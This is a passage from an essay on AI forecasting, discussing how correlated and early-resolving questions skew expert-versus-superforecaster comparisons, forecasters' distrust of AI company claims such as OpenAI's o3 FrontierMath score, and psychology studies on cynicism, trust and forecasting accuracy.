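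The timing of answers also favours optimists. A question about whether AI will do something by 2040 can be settled early only if the answer is yes. The Millennium Prize question therefore counts against the cautious experts now, while any milestones that AI never reaches will not count in their favour for many years. A fair comparison would use only questions whose deadlines have passed, as the institute did with the 38 from its 2022 tournament.

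Those 38 questions included several about AI, but related questions are not independent tests of forecasting skill. Epoch AI observes that scores on the tests in AI Digest's survey rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on one underlying capability. If so, anyone who underestimated that capability will be wrong about mathematics, programming and reading.

Statisticians can estimate how much information related questions contain. If the surprises on each pair of questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

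n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.8, four questions give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred give only about as much as 1.25. Once forecasters have answered a few questions about test scores, adding more hardly helps.

This matters a lot for the table of four AI results from the 2022 tournament. The experts had given each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and a listener who had thought both groups equally credible on AI should now find the experts much more credible. If one surprise about language models explains all four, the ratio is closer to 3, and she should lean towards the experts, though another few years could reverse that judgement.

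Tournament questions also have to be clear enough to score, such as whether a model will get 80% on a test. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that forecasters' accuracy on such questions may not carry over to messier problems. Whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, for example, depends on what it is like, who builds it and what they have learned by then, and no forecaster has a record on anything similar.

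### Distrust and accuracy

The accuracy reports on the 2022 tournament and AI Digest's survey compare forecasters by expertise, timeline or beliefs about risk, but not by whether they trust AI companies. However, some respondents to AI Digest's survey explained their forecasts, and a few expressed suspicion of the companies in their explanations.

Many forecasters expected slow progress on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that would invite scrutiny. This suspicion was reasonable, but it helped make their forecasts too low. Epoch AI thinks a similar suspicion was a small part of why the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from biological and other weapons, which it did. These respondents were right that companies had a motive to play down risks, but they overestimated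 its influence. However, only a few dozen people gave reasons, and Epoch AI was partly guessing when it explained the errors.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and claimed that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Epoch AI's own tests later gave o3 at most 18.7%. A respondent who believed OpenAI completely would have started from an inflated number, but one who ignored the announcement would probably have been further off. This suggests that the best response was to believe most of OpenAI's claim, but the evidence is only suggestive because different people answered before and after the announcement.

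Mellers and colleagues studied related traits in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which examined more than 150,000 forecasts of world events by 743 people. The most accurate forecasters tended to reason well, know a lot about politics and be open-minded, meaning willing to look for evidence against their own opinions. They also revised their forecasts more often. Tetlock thinks that a forecaster's approach matters more than expertise. Someone who distrusts a company but still checks its claims is open-minded in this sense, while a person who dismisses every company announcement unread, or an engineer who dismisses every critic, is not.

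In *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019), Stavrova and Ehlebracht studied a broader kind of distrust: cynicism, which they defined as the belief that people are basically selfish. Most people expected cynics to be cleverer than others, but in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of ability. More able people were cynical mainly where their society gave them good reason to be, while less able people tended to be cynical everywhere. They suggest that blanket cynicism protects people who find it hard to tell when somebody is cheating them.

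*Not Pollyannas* (Carter and Weber, 2010) similarly found that people who were generally more trusting were better at spotting liars, although people usually assume the opposite. Participants watched videos of job interviews in which some of the applicants were lying. The experiment was small, and spotting a liar is different from judging a forecast, because an executive can sincerely predict AGI within ten years and still be wrong.

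All three studies are about people's general habits. Distrust of OpenAI could come from years of reading its announcements carefully, and the average cynic's test scores are not evidence about someone who distrusts it for that reason. LEAP's panellists will keep forecasting until 2028. If the institute asked them now how much they trust each AI company, and on which kinds of claim, it could compare the answers with their forecasting scores within two years.
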